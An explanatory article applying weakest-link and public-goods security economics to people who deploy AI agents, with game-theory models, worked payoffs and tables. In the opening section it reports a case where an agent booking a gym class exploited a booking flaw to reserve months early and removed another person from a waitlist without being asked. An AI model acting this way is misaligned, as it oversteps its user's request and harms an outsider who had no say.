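# Weakest-link security economics and the deployment of AI agents

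## Why one deployer's care protects others

Weakest-link security economics studies shared systems that the least careful participant can compromise. It is part of security economics, which attributes security failures to the fact that the people who would pay for precautions are not the ones harmed without them. Economists built the central models for public projects such as flood defences, and computer scientists later applied them to networks. The models are also relevant to AI agents, which many people and organisations now run on the same internet.

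An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little step-by-step direction. It chooses an action, such as opening a web page or running a command, receives the result, and chooses again until it treats the task as finished. Its deployer is the person or organisation that runs it. The deployer decides which files, accounts and websites the agent can reach and what it may do there. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a calendar but not to cancel appointments. The deployer also decides which actions need a person's approval first and how soon to install fixes for software flaws. In all these decisions, care means the time, money and effort spent to lower the chance or size of harm.

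These choices can come down to a few settings. OpenClaw is a program that lets people run an agent on their own computer. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises one user's test, in which the program's own audit warned that web access was on while sandboxing, which confines an agent to a sealed-off part of the machine, was off. The agent could read, change and delete files outside its work folder. One test on one machine is weak evidence about other installations, but it illustrates what a lapse can look like.

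In that test the files belonged to the person running the agent. Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, relays an Australian case in which an agent harmed someone other than its user. An employee of an AI company asked OpenClaw, running Anthropic's model Claude, to book a place in a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another person from a waitlist without being asked to. That person had no say in what the agent could access or whether anyone was watching it. Requiring the agent to ask before changing a booking might have prevented the removal, but the user would have had to spend time and attention on those requests, and most of the benefit would have gone to the person on the waitlist.

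### Private and external harm

When an agent deletes its deployer's only copy of the year's accounts, the harm is private. The deployer may have misjudged the risk, but they both choose the precautions and bear the loss, so they have every reason to weigh one against the other, and no public-good problem arises. The waitlist case involves an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Externalities can also be good. For example, a deployer who promptly repairs an agent so that criminals cannot take it over to send spam benefits people who will never hear of the repair.

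A security lapse can harm outsiders as well as the firm responsible. When the US credit bureau Equifax lost control of the credit reports of 143 million people in 2017, the company suffered, but much of the damage fell on the people in the files, other institutions and the US government (Moore, *Security Economics*, 2024). *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) includes this outside harm in its model of firms that deploy AI. If a breach has probability *p*, costs the firm *L*, and does *e* dollars of harm to outsiders for each dollar the firm loses, the firm's expected loss is *pL* and society's total expected loss is (1 + *e*)*pL*.

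Suppose a breach would cost a firm $10,000, and closer supervision of its agent would cut the yearly probability from 5% to 2% for $500 a year. The supervision would save the firm only $300 a year on average, so the firm declines it. If outsiders stand to lose as much as the firm does (*e* = 1), the total saving is $600, which exceeds the cost. A firm that counts only its own losses will reject any precaution whose cost lies between its own saving and the total saving.

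Treating external harm as a multiple of private loss works for a data breach, which usually hurts the firm as well, but it works poorly for the gym, where the user lost little or nothing. In that case, expected harm is clearer as *p*(*L* + *E*), with the outsiders' loss *E* as a separate term from the private loss *L*. When *L* is zero, self-interest gives no reason to take care, however large *E* is.

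In 2000, the economist Hal Varian noticed a similar problem among computer owners. Viruses at that time typically used the infected machine to attack the website of a company such as Microsoft. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) recounts his point that a sensible consumer might pay $20 to stop a virus from wrecking his own hard disk, but not to protect someone else from an attack.

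Courts could in principle make the deployer pay, but Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, finds no clear legal answer yet for cases where an agent breaks into another company, so the victim may bear the loss. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, find that the less a profit-maximising firm expects to lose from failures it did not check for, the less it spends on checking its agents' work. If it expects to lose nothing, checking falls to the lowest feasible level. These losses include reputation as well as damages and insurance, so the effect should be strongest where nobody can trace the harm to a particular deployer.

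### Public goods and free riding

When one party's care benefits many others at once, the resulting safety starts to resemble a public good. Moore gives the two standard conditions for such a good: nobody can practicably keep others from enjoying it, and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. An email system with little spam from hijacked agents nearly meets both. Everyone with a mailbox benefits, including deployers who did nothing to secure their own agents. Those deployers are free riding, which means benefiting from others' care while taking less care themselves.

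The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes free riding, where some people contribute and the rest benefit without contributing, from cases where the same reasoning leads everyone not to contribute, so the good is never produced. The second case is still a free rider problem, even though nobody free rides.

Security is not always a public good. Moore observes that providers can often choose whether outsiders share in a protection. Microsoft, for example, once gave security updates only to customers with verified licences, but later gave them to everybody because the improvement helped others too. Still, the broad diagnosis of underinvestment has held up for two decades. In *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, Dykstra and Yurcik (2026) find that both cybersecurity and public health suffer from underinvestment because those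 who pay for an improvement cannot collect all of its benefits.

### The island of Anarchia

The way separate efforts combine determines how bad the underinvestment gets and whose fault it is. The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this in a 1983 paper in *Public Choice* with the story of Anarchia, a low-lying island without a government. Each inhabitant builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. Seawater that gets over the lowest dike floods the whole island, so everyone is only as protected as the height of that dike allows.

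*Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), a blog post on behavioural economics, uses the example of four landowners building dikes. If Andy expects the other three to build high, he does best to build high too, because a low dike would save him some labour but flood his land. If he expects even one of them to build low, his land will flood whatever he does, so he does better to build low and save the labour. Everyone building high and everyone building low are both Nash equilibria, meaning that no landowner can gain by changing only their own choice.

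The smallest version of the game has two players. Contributing costs 1, and each player receives a benefit of 2 only if both contribute. Each therefore gains 1 if both contribute, a player who contributes alone loses 1, and both get nothing if neither contributes. The players could be two firms whose agents can open the same customer file, where contributing means supervising one's agent. If the other firm's agent runs unsupervised and a thief can reach the file through it, paying for supervision gains the first firm nothing, so mutual neglect is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual supervision is also an equilibrium, and it is the social optimum, the set of choices that maximises total benefit minus total cost across all players. Hirshleifer expected people to settle on the good equilibrium, but later experiments put that in doubt.

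Hirshleifer was writing for public economists, whose usual theory added up everyone's contributions. His alternatives reached computer security about twenty years later, through puzzles that technical faults could not explain. American banks generally had to refund customers who disputed a card transaction, while British banks could usually insist that the customer was mistaken or lying. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore thought this was because bank staff knew that complaints would go nowhere and became careless. A comparison of two countries cannot rule out other causes, but it convinced a number of researchers that incentives deserved attention.

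In a New York Times column, *Managing Online Security Risks* (2000), Varian blamed the internet's weakness on people more than on technology. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Economics* recounts how he and Varian compared cases in 2001 and then, with others, organised the June 2002 Berkeley workshop that launched security economics as a field. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applied Hirshleifer's rules to computer systems.

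### Three ways for care to add up

Varian illustrates the rules with a city under attack. The city may have one wall whose strength depends on the combined work of all its builders. The wall may instead vary in height, so that the attackers' chances depend on its lowest point. Or the city may have several walls, of which only the highest matters. According to Anderson, Hirshleifer's example of the last case was a city whose missile defence depends on the single best defensive shot.

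The levels of care taken by *n* parties are *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ. An aggregation rule combines these numbers into one level of safety, *X*. The table shows *X* under each rule for four parties whose levels of care are 3, 3, 3 and 1.

| Rule | Formula | Safety at 3, 3, 3, 1 | If the 1 becomes 2 | If one 3 becomes 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Best shot | *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
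| Total effort | *X* = *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ | 10 | 11 | 11 |

The changes along each row are informative, but levels can't be compared across rows. Under weakest link, extra care is wasted unless it comes from the least careful deployer. Under best shot, extra care from that deployer is wasted. Under total effort, extra care helps equally whether it comes from that deployer or another.

Real systems often fall between the sum and the minimum. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to the original paper, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. Weights of 1 on every contribution produce the sum, and a weight of 1 on the smallest with 0 on the rest produces the minimum. With weights of 1, ½, 0 and 0, the four parties above would have a safety level of 2.5, and the least careful party would matter most, but the second least careful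 would also matter.

Varian then adds costs and benefits. If *P*(*X*) is the probability that the system works, *v*ᵢ the value of a working system to party *i*, and *c*ᵢ the cost of each unit of its care *x*ᵢ, then that party's expected payoff is *P*(*X*)*v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. Society's payoff is the sum of all the parties' payoffs. The externality arises because a party choosing for itself leaves out what a working system is worth to the others.

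The weakest-link rule may apply when several firms' AI agents share access to a confidential file, because a thief can reach it through whichever agent has the loosest permissions. Best shot seems to fit when many deployers use the same agent program and one skilled team finds a dangerous flaw and supplies a repair, provided the others install it. Total effort may apply when thousands of agents send requests to a public booking site, because each deployer who limits its own agent's requests slightly reduces the load. These assignments are provisional. Each assumes something about how harm spreads, and evidence from actual incidents could overturn it.

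Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, distinguish protection, which all parties share and which makes a successful attack less likely, from self-insurance, such as backups, which reduces only the owner's loss and so falls outside the aggregation rules. In their model, a party's expected loss is *pL*(1 − *s*)(1 − *H*), where *p* is now the chance of an attack, *s* is the party's own self-insurance and *H* is the joint protection given by the aggregation rule. A party with complete self-insurance (*s* = 1) loses nothing however low *H* is, so it has no selfish reason to contribute to joint protection. A deployer with excellent backups may therefore do less to protect others than a deployer with none.

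### Where the island misleads

On Anarchia, the owner of the lowest dike is flooded along with everyone else, so each islander has a reason to build when the others do. A deployer whose agent harms only strangers has no such self-interested reason to match its neighbours' care, even if the lowest level of care among deployers still determines how safe those strangers are.

Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, raises the different objection that an islander can build a dike around all of their own land, including the side that faces the neighbour. This makes protection partly private, though more expensive. Take a square island with two owners, each holding half, where a dike of a given height costs one unit per side of the square. Each half has a coastline two sides long, so guarding it costs two units. A third unit closes the inland border and keeps the owner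 dry whatever the neighbour does. If the neighbour then guards only the remaining coast, the island spends five units where cooperation would have needed four.

Like someone who builds an inland dike, a deployer can often protect itself when others are careless. A firm can keep its confidential files out of a workspace that other firms' agents use, or refuse messages from those agents, at some loss of convenience. Whether the weakest-link rule applies to a given harm depends partly on how difficult or expensive this separation is. The person on the gym's waitlist had no way to separate themselves, though the gym could protect them by repairing its booking software.

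## What each party chooses under the three rules

A self-interested party with Varian's payoff, *P*(*X*)*v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, adds care as long as the next unit raises *P*(*X*)*v*ᵢ by more than its cost *c*ᵢ, and stops when the two are equal. How much that unit raises *X* depends on the aggregation rule and on what the others have chosen, so the same two parties can behave differently under different rules. Varian assumes that *P* rises with *X* at a diminishing rate, so early precautions do more good than later ones. In his basic model, all parties choose at the same time, and no attacker adjusts to their choices.

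Suppose two deployers, A and B, run AI agents on a system they share. Each gains 10 (say, in thousands of dollars) if the system stays safe. A unit of care costs A 1 and B 5, perhaps because A has security staff and B has to hire a consultant. Let the probability of safety be *P*(*X*) = 1 − e^(−*X*). With no care, the system is certain to fail. One unit gives a 63% chance of safety and two units give 86%, because each unit removes 63% of the remaining risk. The numbers are invented, but the functional form is common in this literature. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015), for instance, also combines exponential risk with linear costs.

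The chance of failure is e^(−*X*), which is also the slope of *P*. Each small increase in safety is therefore worth *v*ᵢe^(−*X*) per unit to party *i*. A party acting alone stops when *v*ᵢe^(−*X*) = *c*ᵢ, which gives *X* = ln(*v*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ) and *P* = 1 − *c*ᵢ/*v*ᵢ. The standalone level of *X* is ln 10 = 2.30 for A and ln 2 = 0.69 for B.

### Total effort

If A supplies 2.30 units, the system has a 10% chance of failing, and further care is worth 10 × 0.1 = 1 per unit to either deployer. This equals A's cost, so A stops there, but it is far below B's cost of 5, so B supplies nothing. No other pair of choices is stable. If B did supply some care, A would cut its own by the same amount, the total would stay at 2.30, and B would do better to stop. Varian's general result is that the party with the highest ratio of value to cost supplies all the care and everyone else free rides. If the ratios are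 equal, the total is still fixed but the parties can divide it in any way. Here A ends up with 9 − 2.30 = 6.70 and B with 9.

The social optimum includes the system's value to both deployers, so care should increase until 20e^(−*X*) = 1, at *X* = ln 20 = 3.00 and *P* = 0.95. A should still provide all the care because its care costs less, but A would then get only 6.50 while B would get 9.50. If B paid A 0.30 for the extra care, both would be better off. Fining A an amount equal to B's loss whenever the system fails would also raise A's care to 3.00, as Varian shows.

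In equilibrium, the party with the higher cost can also end up doing the work. Suppose B is a hospital that values the system at 60. B's ratio of value to cost is now 12, compared with 10 for A, so B supplies ln 12 = 2.48 units of care at a cost of 12.42 and A free rides, even though A could have supplied the same care for 2.48.

Letting one deployer commit first can lower reliability. If the values are again 10 each but B's cost is 1.5, B's standalone level is 1.90, which gives *P* = 0.85. If A moves first and visibly does nothing, B will supply the 1.90. A then gets 8.50, more than the 6.70 from doing the work itself, and reliability falls from 0.90 to 0.85. If B's cost were 5, A would not gain by doing nothing, because B would stop at 0.69 and leave A with only 5. Varian finds that under total effort, moving in sequence never gives more reliability than moving at once, and that the loss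 disappears if the party with the lower ratio of value to cost goes first. A two-person experiment by Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, found lower contributions under sequential play in one version, as predicted, but the first movers did not get their predicted advantage.

Such complete free riding depends on assuming that every unit of care costs the same. In practice the first measures often take little effort (turning on a sandbox may take a minute) and later ones take much more. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) includes a two-party security game in which cost rises with the square of protection. A party's best choice, as a fraction of full protection, is *V*/*c* times the gap between the other party's protection and full protection, where *V* is the value of safety and *c* now sets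 how steeply costs rise. If *V* is a quarter of *c*, both parties choose a fifth of full protection. Neither free rides completely, but both do too little, since a third each would be best for the pair. If each assumed that the other would provide nothing, each would choose a quarter, which would offset some of the free riding. This pessimism leaves both better off as long as *V*/*c* is below about 0.78.

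Free riding also weakens when a deployer's own care protects it better than others' care does. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* studies such cases as weighted total effort. In the worked example, if each deployer's care protected the other only a fifth as well as it protected itself, A would supply 2.25 and B would add 0.24, because A's care would no longer cover B well.

Varian's parties also do not compete for customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider of a language model and several rival firms that build on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, while the provider may invest too little because it does not collect all the value that its safety work creates. Competition may therefore counteract free riding among deployers. However, where most of the harm falls on outsiders,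 firms can invest more than the level that maximises industry profit and still invest too little.

### Weakest link

Suppose the system is only as safe as the less careful deployer makes it, and both have chosen 0.3 units of care. The chance of failure is 74%. If B cuts back a little, safety falls too, and B loses 7.4 per unit of care cut while saving 5. If B adds care, B spends more but safety stays at 0.3 because A has not moved. A has the same reasons not to change. So 0.3 each is a Nash equilibrium, as are 0.5 each and zero each.

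The range ends at 0.69 because above that level B saves more by cutting back than it loses in safety, whatever A does. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, prove that for any number of parties, the equilibria are exactly the common levels from zero up to the lowest standalone level. Both deployers prefer the higher equilibria. At zero they get nothing, and at 0.69 they get 4.31 and 1.53.

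Even the best equilibrium falls short of the optimum here. Raising safety by one unit now costs 6 because both parties must pay, so they should add care until 20e^(−*X*) = 6, which gives *X* = 1.20 and *P* = 0.70.

| Outcome | A's care | B's care | *P* | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort, equilibrium | 2.30 | 0 | 0.90 | 6.70 | 9.00 |
| Total effort, optimum | 3.00 | 0 | 0.95 | 6.50 | 9.50 |
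| Weakest link, best equilibrium | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 4.31 | 1.53 |
| Weakest link, optimum | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 5.80 | 0.98 |

The optimum is less reliable under weakest link than under total effort. Varian shows that this is always so, because safety takes more effort when everybody has to contribute. Moving to the optimum would require compensating the deployer who loses by it, which is the careful one under total effort and the careless one under weakest link. Under weakest link, A cannot make the system more reliable by taking more care itself, but it can pay B to take more. If A paid B 1 in return for 1.20 units of care, A would have 4.80 and B 1.98, both more than in the best equilibrium.

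Moving in sequence helps under this rule. If A goes first, it knows that B will match any level up to 0.69 and go no higher. A loses by choosing less and wastes money by choosing more, so it chooses 0.69. If B goes first, it knows that A will match any level up to 2.30, so B chooses the level it prefers, which is also 0.69. Either way, the only remaining equilibrium is the best one. This is why Hirshleifer was optimistic even about parties with no fixed order of play. The argument holds only if the second party can see what the first has done and trusts that it will last. A firm could meet the first condition by letting its partner inspect its agents' permissions, but not by making a promise to be careful that the partner couldn't check.

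### What more parties do

When all parties value the system equally, *P* = 1 − *c*/*v* gives the equilibrium for any number of parties. Under total effort, *c* is the lowest cost in the group, and in the best weakest-link equilibrium it is the highest. As more parties join, the lowest cost can fall but not rise, and the highest can rise but not fall, so reliability tends to increase with group size under total effort and decrease under weakest link.

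The effect can be large. Suppose each deployer values safety at 10 and has a cost equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10. Among *n* deployers, the lowest cost then averages 10/(*n* + 1) and the highest averages 10*n*/(*n* + 1), which gives the expected values of *P* below.

| Deployers | Total effort, equilibrium | Total effort, optimum | Weakest link, best equilibrium | Weakest link, optimum |
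|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

As the group grows, the weakest-link optimum stays the same because it depends on the average cost of care, which does not change. The equilibrium falls because it depends on the deployer with the highest cost of care, and a larger group has more extreme members. With these numbers, the loss comes from differences in cost among the deployers.

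When deployers are identical, the weakest-link loss disappears. If everyone's value is 10 and everyone's cost is 1, each deployer supplies 2.30 units in the best equilibrium. A planner for *n* such deployers would weigh a marginal gain of 10*n*e^(−*X*) against a marginal cost of *n*. The *n* cancels, so the planner would also choose 2.30 units each. Under total effort, identical deployers still supply 2.30 units between them however many there are, but the optimum rises to ln(10*n*), or 4.61 for ten deployers, because each unit benefits more people. Free riding therefore worsens as the number of deployers grows, even though reliability stays the same.

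The favorable result for identical parties has two qualifications. The first is that the parties must know they are identical. In Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, each party knows only its own cost. Even when all costs are drawn from the same distribution, so that the parties are identical in advance, the best weakest-link equilibrium is inefficient. This case is probably more realistic, since deployers rarely know each other's supervision costs.

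The other is that a group may not reach the best equilibrium, and several arguments suggest that large groups are less likely to. *An experimental study of costly coordination* (Goeree and Holt, 2005) uses a potential function, a formula whose slope with respect to each party's care matches that of the party's own payoff. People who adjust by trial and error and make small mistakes tend to settle at the equilibrium where this function peaks. For identical parties under weakest link, the function is one party's benefit minus everyone's costs. In the worked example with identical deployers, it is 10(1 − e^(−*x*)) − *nx*, which peaks at *x* = ln(10/*n*). Two deployers would settle at 1.61, with *P* = 0.80. Five would settle at 0.69, with *P* = 0.50, and ten would take no care at all, although 2.30 each remains both an equilibrium and the optimum. Intuitively, a party that takes more care than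 the least careful one wastes money, and the more parties there are, the more likely it is that one of them will take little care.

Cornes and Hartley reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They take a series of rules that approach the minimum by giving more and more weight to the lower contributions. Each rule has a single equilibrium, and these equilibria converge on one that is worse for everyone than the best weakest-link equilibrium. In one of their examples, each party divides a fixed income between private spending and a shared good. Everyone gives half in the best equilibrium, but only 1/(*n* + 1) in the limit, or a tenth with nine parties. In both arguments, the parties end up behaving as if care cost *n* times its actual price. Riechmann (2005) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion in *Some Theory of Group Size and Inter–Group Competition as Coordination Devices*.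 In that model of repeated play, only the worst equilibrium survives occasional mistakes in the long run, whatever the number of parties, though better equilibria are more secure in smaller groups.

These arguments are compatible with Hirshleifer's because they describe different circumstances. People have good reason to move to the best equilibrium if they can watch one another commit, but not if they must guess what the others will do. Varian's weakest-link figures are best read as an upper limit for many deployers who are strangers to one another.

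### When parties can insure themselves

Parties can also use self-insurance, such as backups. In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang solve their model with this option for any number of identical parties, and also consider attackers who target the least protected. Protection and self-insurance each range from 0 to 1. For example, an unprotected party might have an expected loss *pL* of 100, while full protection costs 20 and full self-insurance costs 40. Because all costs are linear, a party will usually choose either 0 or 1 for each.

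Their version of total effort uses the average level of protection where Varian uses the sum. With *N* parties, one party's full protection therefore lowers its own expected loss by only 100/*N*. With four parties the reduction is 25, which exceeds the cost of 20. With six it is 16.7, so protection is no longer worthwhile for an individual party. A planner would still have everyone protect at any group size, because 20 each is cheaper than any alternative. Even four parties may not all protect, because the proof in the longer workshop paper by Grossklags and colleagues implies that everyone protecting and everyone self-insuring are both equilibria at these prices. Protection would be the only outcome if self-insurance cost more than 95, almost as much as the loss itself.

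The two models share a name, but reliability rises with the number of parties in one and protection disappears in the other. They differ because they make different assumptions about what a new party brings. If ten deployers all help to check one shared database, the tenth adds effort and nothing new to defend, so it makes sense to sum their efforts. If each deployer also brings an AI agent that criminals might hijack, the tenth adds a target as well, and the average effort describes the situation better. Most harms that grow with the number of agents in use look more like the second case, so Varian's optimistic result about large groups needs checking before it is applied to them.

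Under weakest link, self-insurance removes the lower part of the range of equilibria. If everyone protects at level *h*, each party pays 20*h* and still expects to lose 100(1 − *h*). The total is 28 at a level of 0.9, which is less than the 40 that self-insurance costs. At 0.5 the total is 60, so everyone would rather self-insure. The two options cost the same at 0.75. Any common level above that remains an equilibrium, and at any level below it the parties switch to self-insurance and stop protecting. Full protection by everyone is the best equilibrium and is again the social optimum.

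That equilibrium is fragile in a large group because if one party defects, meaning that it takes no care, the minimum falls to zero and everyone else's protection becomes worthless. If each party independently defects with probability ε, the probability that at least one of *N* parties defects is 1 − (1 − ε)^*N*. With ε at 1%, this is 10% for ten parties, 63% for a hundred and over 99% for five hundred.

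Parties may give up on protection before anyone defects. A party that protects pays 20 and loses another 100 if any other party defects, while self-insurance costs 40, so protection is better only if the chance of a defection among the others is below 20%. With ε at 1%, this holds in a group of 23 but not in a group of 24, where every party does better to self-insure, even if it had intended to protect.

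A hundred parties at these prices could tolerate a defection probability of about 0.2% each, so Grossklags and colleagues overstate the risk for a group of a given size when they write that the slightest rumour of a defection is enough to end protection. The formula also assumes that lapses are independent. If many deployers use the same program with the same default settings, they will tend to lapse together, and the chance that at least one of them does is lower than the formula gives. Still, the level of trust that sustains protection among ten parties may be far too low for a thousand.

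Differences between parties make protection harder to sustain. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) show in *Security and Insurance Management in Networks with Heterogeneous Agents* that, under the weakest-link rule, a group cannot sustain full protection if even one party's self-insurance costs less than its protection. That party would self-insure even if all the others were fully protected, and the others, knowing this, would gain nothing by protecting. One deployer with cheap backups could therefore lead a whole group to give up joint protection.

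### Best shot

Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, with the party that has the highest ratio of value to cost supplying everything. This holds in the worked example, where A supplies 2.30 and B, whose costs are high, prefers to free ride. It is not an equilibrium for B to supply the 0.69 it would choose alone while A does nothing, because A would get 5 by relying on B and 6.70 by taking over.

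Total effort and best shot are no longer equivalent when the two deployers are more alike. Suppose B's cost is again 1.5, so that B alone would supply 1.90. Under total effort, A would raise this to 2.30, because the extra 0.41 units cost 0.41 and are worth 0.50 to A. B would then cut back until A did all the work. Under best shot, A would have to supply the whole 2.30 itself to improve on B's 1.90. That would leave A with 6.70, while free riding gives it 8.50. B working alone is therefore an equilibrium, as is A working alone, and both exist whenever B's cost is below about 3.30. Cornes and Hartley prove that, in general, best shot has one equilibrium for each party whose standalone level is high enough that all the others are content to free ride. Varian is still right that the optimum under either rule is for A to supply 3.00. If B does the work instead, reliability is 0.85 instead of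 the possible 0.95.

Best shot has protection equilibria when the parties are identical, although *Secure or Insure?* claims it has none. If one party protects fully at the same prices and the rest do nothing, the protector pays 20. If it stopped, it would face an expected loss of 100 or pay 40 to self-insure, so it keeps protecting. The others pay nothing and lose nothing, so they can't do better by changing their choice. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and a group of *N* identical parties has *N* such equilibria, one for each possible protector.

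*Secure or Insure?* establishes only that identical parties who all react at the same moment will not find these equilibria. If nobody is protecting, everyone's best reply is to protect, but once everyone is protecting, everyone's best reply is to stop, and the cycle repeats. A later paper by the same authors, on differing parties, is more careful. It reports an equilibrium in which one party protects and the others free ride, and describes such equilibria as "not reached" in the earlier paper's synchronised play. It also shows that if the parties start from random levels of protection, the chance of reaching such an equilibrium shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If the parties move one at a time, the cycle never starts, because once one party protects, the others have a reason not to.

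The difficulty under best shot is therefore deciding who will protect. Suppose nobody can tell who will step forward, and each identical party protects with the same probability. In equilibrium, each is indifferent between paying 20 and risking a loss of 100, so the chance that none of the others protects must be 20%. The chance that nobody at all protects rises with the number of parties, from 4% with two to 17% with ten and close to 20% with a hundred.

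A payment can settle which party provides the shared good. In an example from Cornes and Hartley, two parties each have an income of 8, and either could end up providing the good. If the party that expects to provide it gives 4 to the other, only the recipient, now richer, has reason to provide anything, and it provides 6 where the first would have provided 4. Both are better off than if the first had provided the good. Among deployers, the equivalent might be to pay one capable team to find and repair flaws for everybody.

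Even if the parties agree on who should act, that party won't buy protection that costs more than it stands to lose. If full protection cost 150 and each party's expected loss were still 100, each would self-insure for 40 instead. A hundred parties would then spend 4,000 to reduce a harm that one of them could have prevented for 150.

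## How much of the risk comes from the least careful deployers

The first step in judging how much of a risk comes from careless deployers is to identify which aggregation rule the harm follows. An analyst can do this by estimating how far expected harm would fall if one deployer took slightly more care while everyone else's care stayed fixed, then repeating the estimate for another deployer. The rule is weakest link if harm falls only when the least careful deployer improves, best shot if it falls only when the most careful one improves, and total effort if it falls by about the same amount whoever improves.

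Suppose three firms' agents can all open the same confidential file. Two of the firms require a person to approve anything their agent sends outside, but the third doesn't, so a thief's easiest route is through the third firm's agent. Adding an approval step there would close that route. Adding a second approver at either of the other firms would hardly change the expected harm, because the easiest route would still be open. At the busy booking site mentioned earlier, by contrast, a hundred fewer requests a day would help equally no matter which deployer's agent stopped sending them.

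The test can mislead when deployers tie for least careful. If two of the three firms lacked the approval step, fixing either one alone would achieve nothing, and someone who tried the firms one at a time would wrongly conclude that no firm's care mattered. For the test to work, the tied deployers have to improve together.

The test also ignores how deployers respond to each other. It describes how their care affects safety, but predicting how much care they will take is a separate problem. In the earlier total-effort example, extra care from deployer B would make the system safer if A's care stayed the same, but A would cut its care by the same amount, so the system would be no safer.

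### Between the minimum and the maximum

For many harms the test will give a mixed answer: a large improvement when the least careful deployer takes more care and a small one when anybody else does. One formula covers the whole range:

*X* = [(*x*₁^*r* + … + *x*ₙ^*r*) / *n*]^(1/*r*)

The value of *r* sets how much the low levels of care count. At *r* = 1, *X* is the ordinary average, which Grossklags and colleagues use as their version of total effort. *X* approaches the minimum as *r* falls towards minus infinity and the maximum as *r* rises towards infinity. The formula is undefined at *r* = 0, but values of *r* close to zero give something close to the geometric mean. Cornes and Hartley analyse a general version that lets some parties count for more than others, and call cases with *r* below 1 "weaker link" and cases with *r* above 1 "better shot". The table applies the formula to the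 same four parties as before.

| *r* | Safety at 3, 3, 3, 1 | If the 1 becomes 2 | If one 3 becomes 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ (minimum) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −5 | 1.32 | 2.47 | 1.32 |
| −1 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 2.09 |
| 1 (average) | 2.50 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 2.83 | 2.86 | 3.28 |
| ∞ (maximum) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

At *r* = −5 the rule is already very close to weakest link, because the extra care of a party at level 3 adds less than 0.001 to safety.

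An analyst can use the marginal test to choose a value for *r*. A small increase in party *i*'s care raises *X* by (1/*n*)(*X*/*x*ᵢ)^(1−*r*) per unit, so an increase by a party at level 1 has 3^(1−*r*) times the effect of the same increase by a party at level 3. That is 9 times the effect at *r* = −1, the same effect at *r* = 1 and 1/81 of the effect at *r* = 5. An analyst who judged the improvement to be nine times as useful at the less careful party would therefore set *r* at −1. But care has no natural unit, so counting hours of supervision and counting permissions removed could give different values of *r* for the same system.

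The value of *r* also affects free riding. Under Varian's sum, one party does all the work. Cornes and Hartley find that when *r* is below 1, every party takes some care in any equilibrium with some safety, though its contribution may be tiny. This is because a little more care from a party taking almost none adds a great deal of safety. If *r* is far enough below zero, a party takes more care when the others do, like the islanders on Anarchia.

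Every negative value of *r* also implies that one party taking no care brings *X* to zero, however careful the rest are. That may be true of a shared file, but it is hard to believe of a thousand deployers who mostly have nothing to do with one another. A rule based on probabilities is more realistic for them.

### When any one failure is enough

In a weakest-link system, the risk depends only on the least careful deployer, but when a single failure is enough to cause the harm, the risk can still depend on all of them. Suppose deployer *i* has probability *p*ᵢ of causing an incident in a given year, and the deployers' failures are independent. The chance that nobody fails is (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), and the chance of at least one incident is 1 minus that product. Every deployer's risk appears in the product, so extra care from any of them lowers the chance of an incident.

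On the island of Anarchia, the same flood hits every dike at once. Any flood high enough to top a taller dike also tops the lowest one, so only the lowest dike's height matters. Deployers' accidents, by contrast, mostly happen separately, and a careful deployer can have an accident in a year when the careless ones happen to avoid them.

Suppose 990 careful deployers each have a 0.01% chance of causing an incident in a year, and ten careless ones each have a 5% chance. The chance of at least one incident is 46%. It falls to 43% if the 990 halve their risk, and to 30% if the ten halve theirs instead. The careless 1% of deployers account for 0.5 of the 0.6 incidents expected each year, or 83%. But if they all shut down, there would still be a 9% chance of an incident.

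Now suppose that a single event, such as the discovery of a flaw in a program they all use, tests every deployer on the same day, and that the careful ones fail only if all the careless ones do. The chance of at least one incident is then 5%, the same as the risk of a single careless deployer. Under this pure weakest-link rule, halving the risk of the ten careless deployers would halve that chance, while halving the risk of the 990 careful ones would not change it. Real deployers probably fall somewhere in between, since they share software but differ in what they let it do.

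We can also convert the probabilities back into levels of care. If each unit of care removes 63% of the remaining risk, as in the earlier examples, a party at level *x* has a failure probability of e^(−*x*). Four parties at levels 3, 3, 3 and 1 then have as many expected failures as four parties all at level 2.05. Raising the least careful party from 1 to 2 increases this equivalent level to 2.64, while raising one of the others from 3 to 4 increases it to 2.11. These are almost the numbers in the *r* = −1 row of the table. When failures are independent, the least careful party therefore matters much more than the others, but the others still matter.

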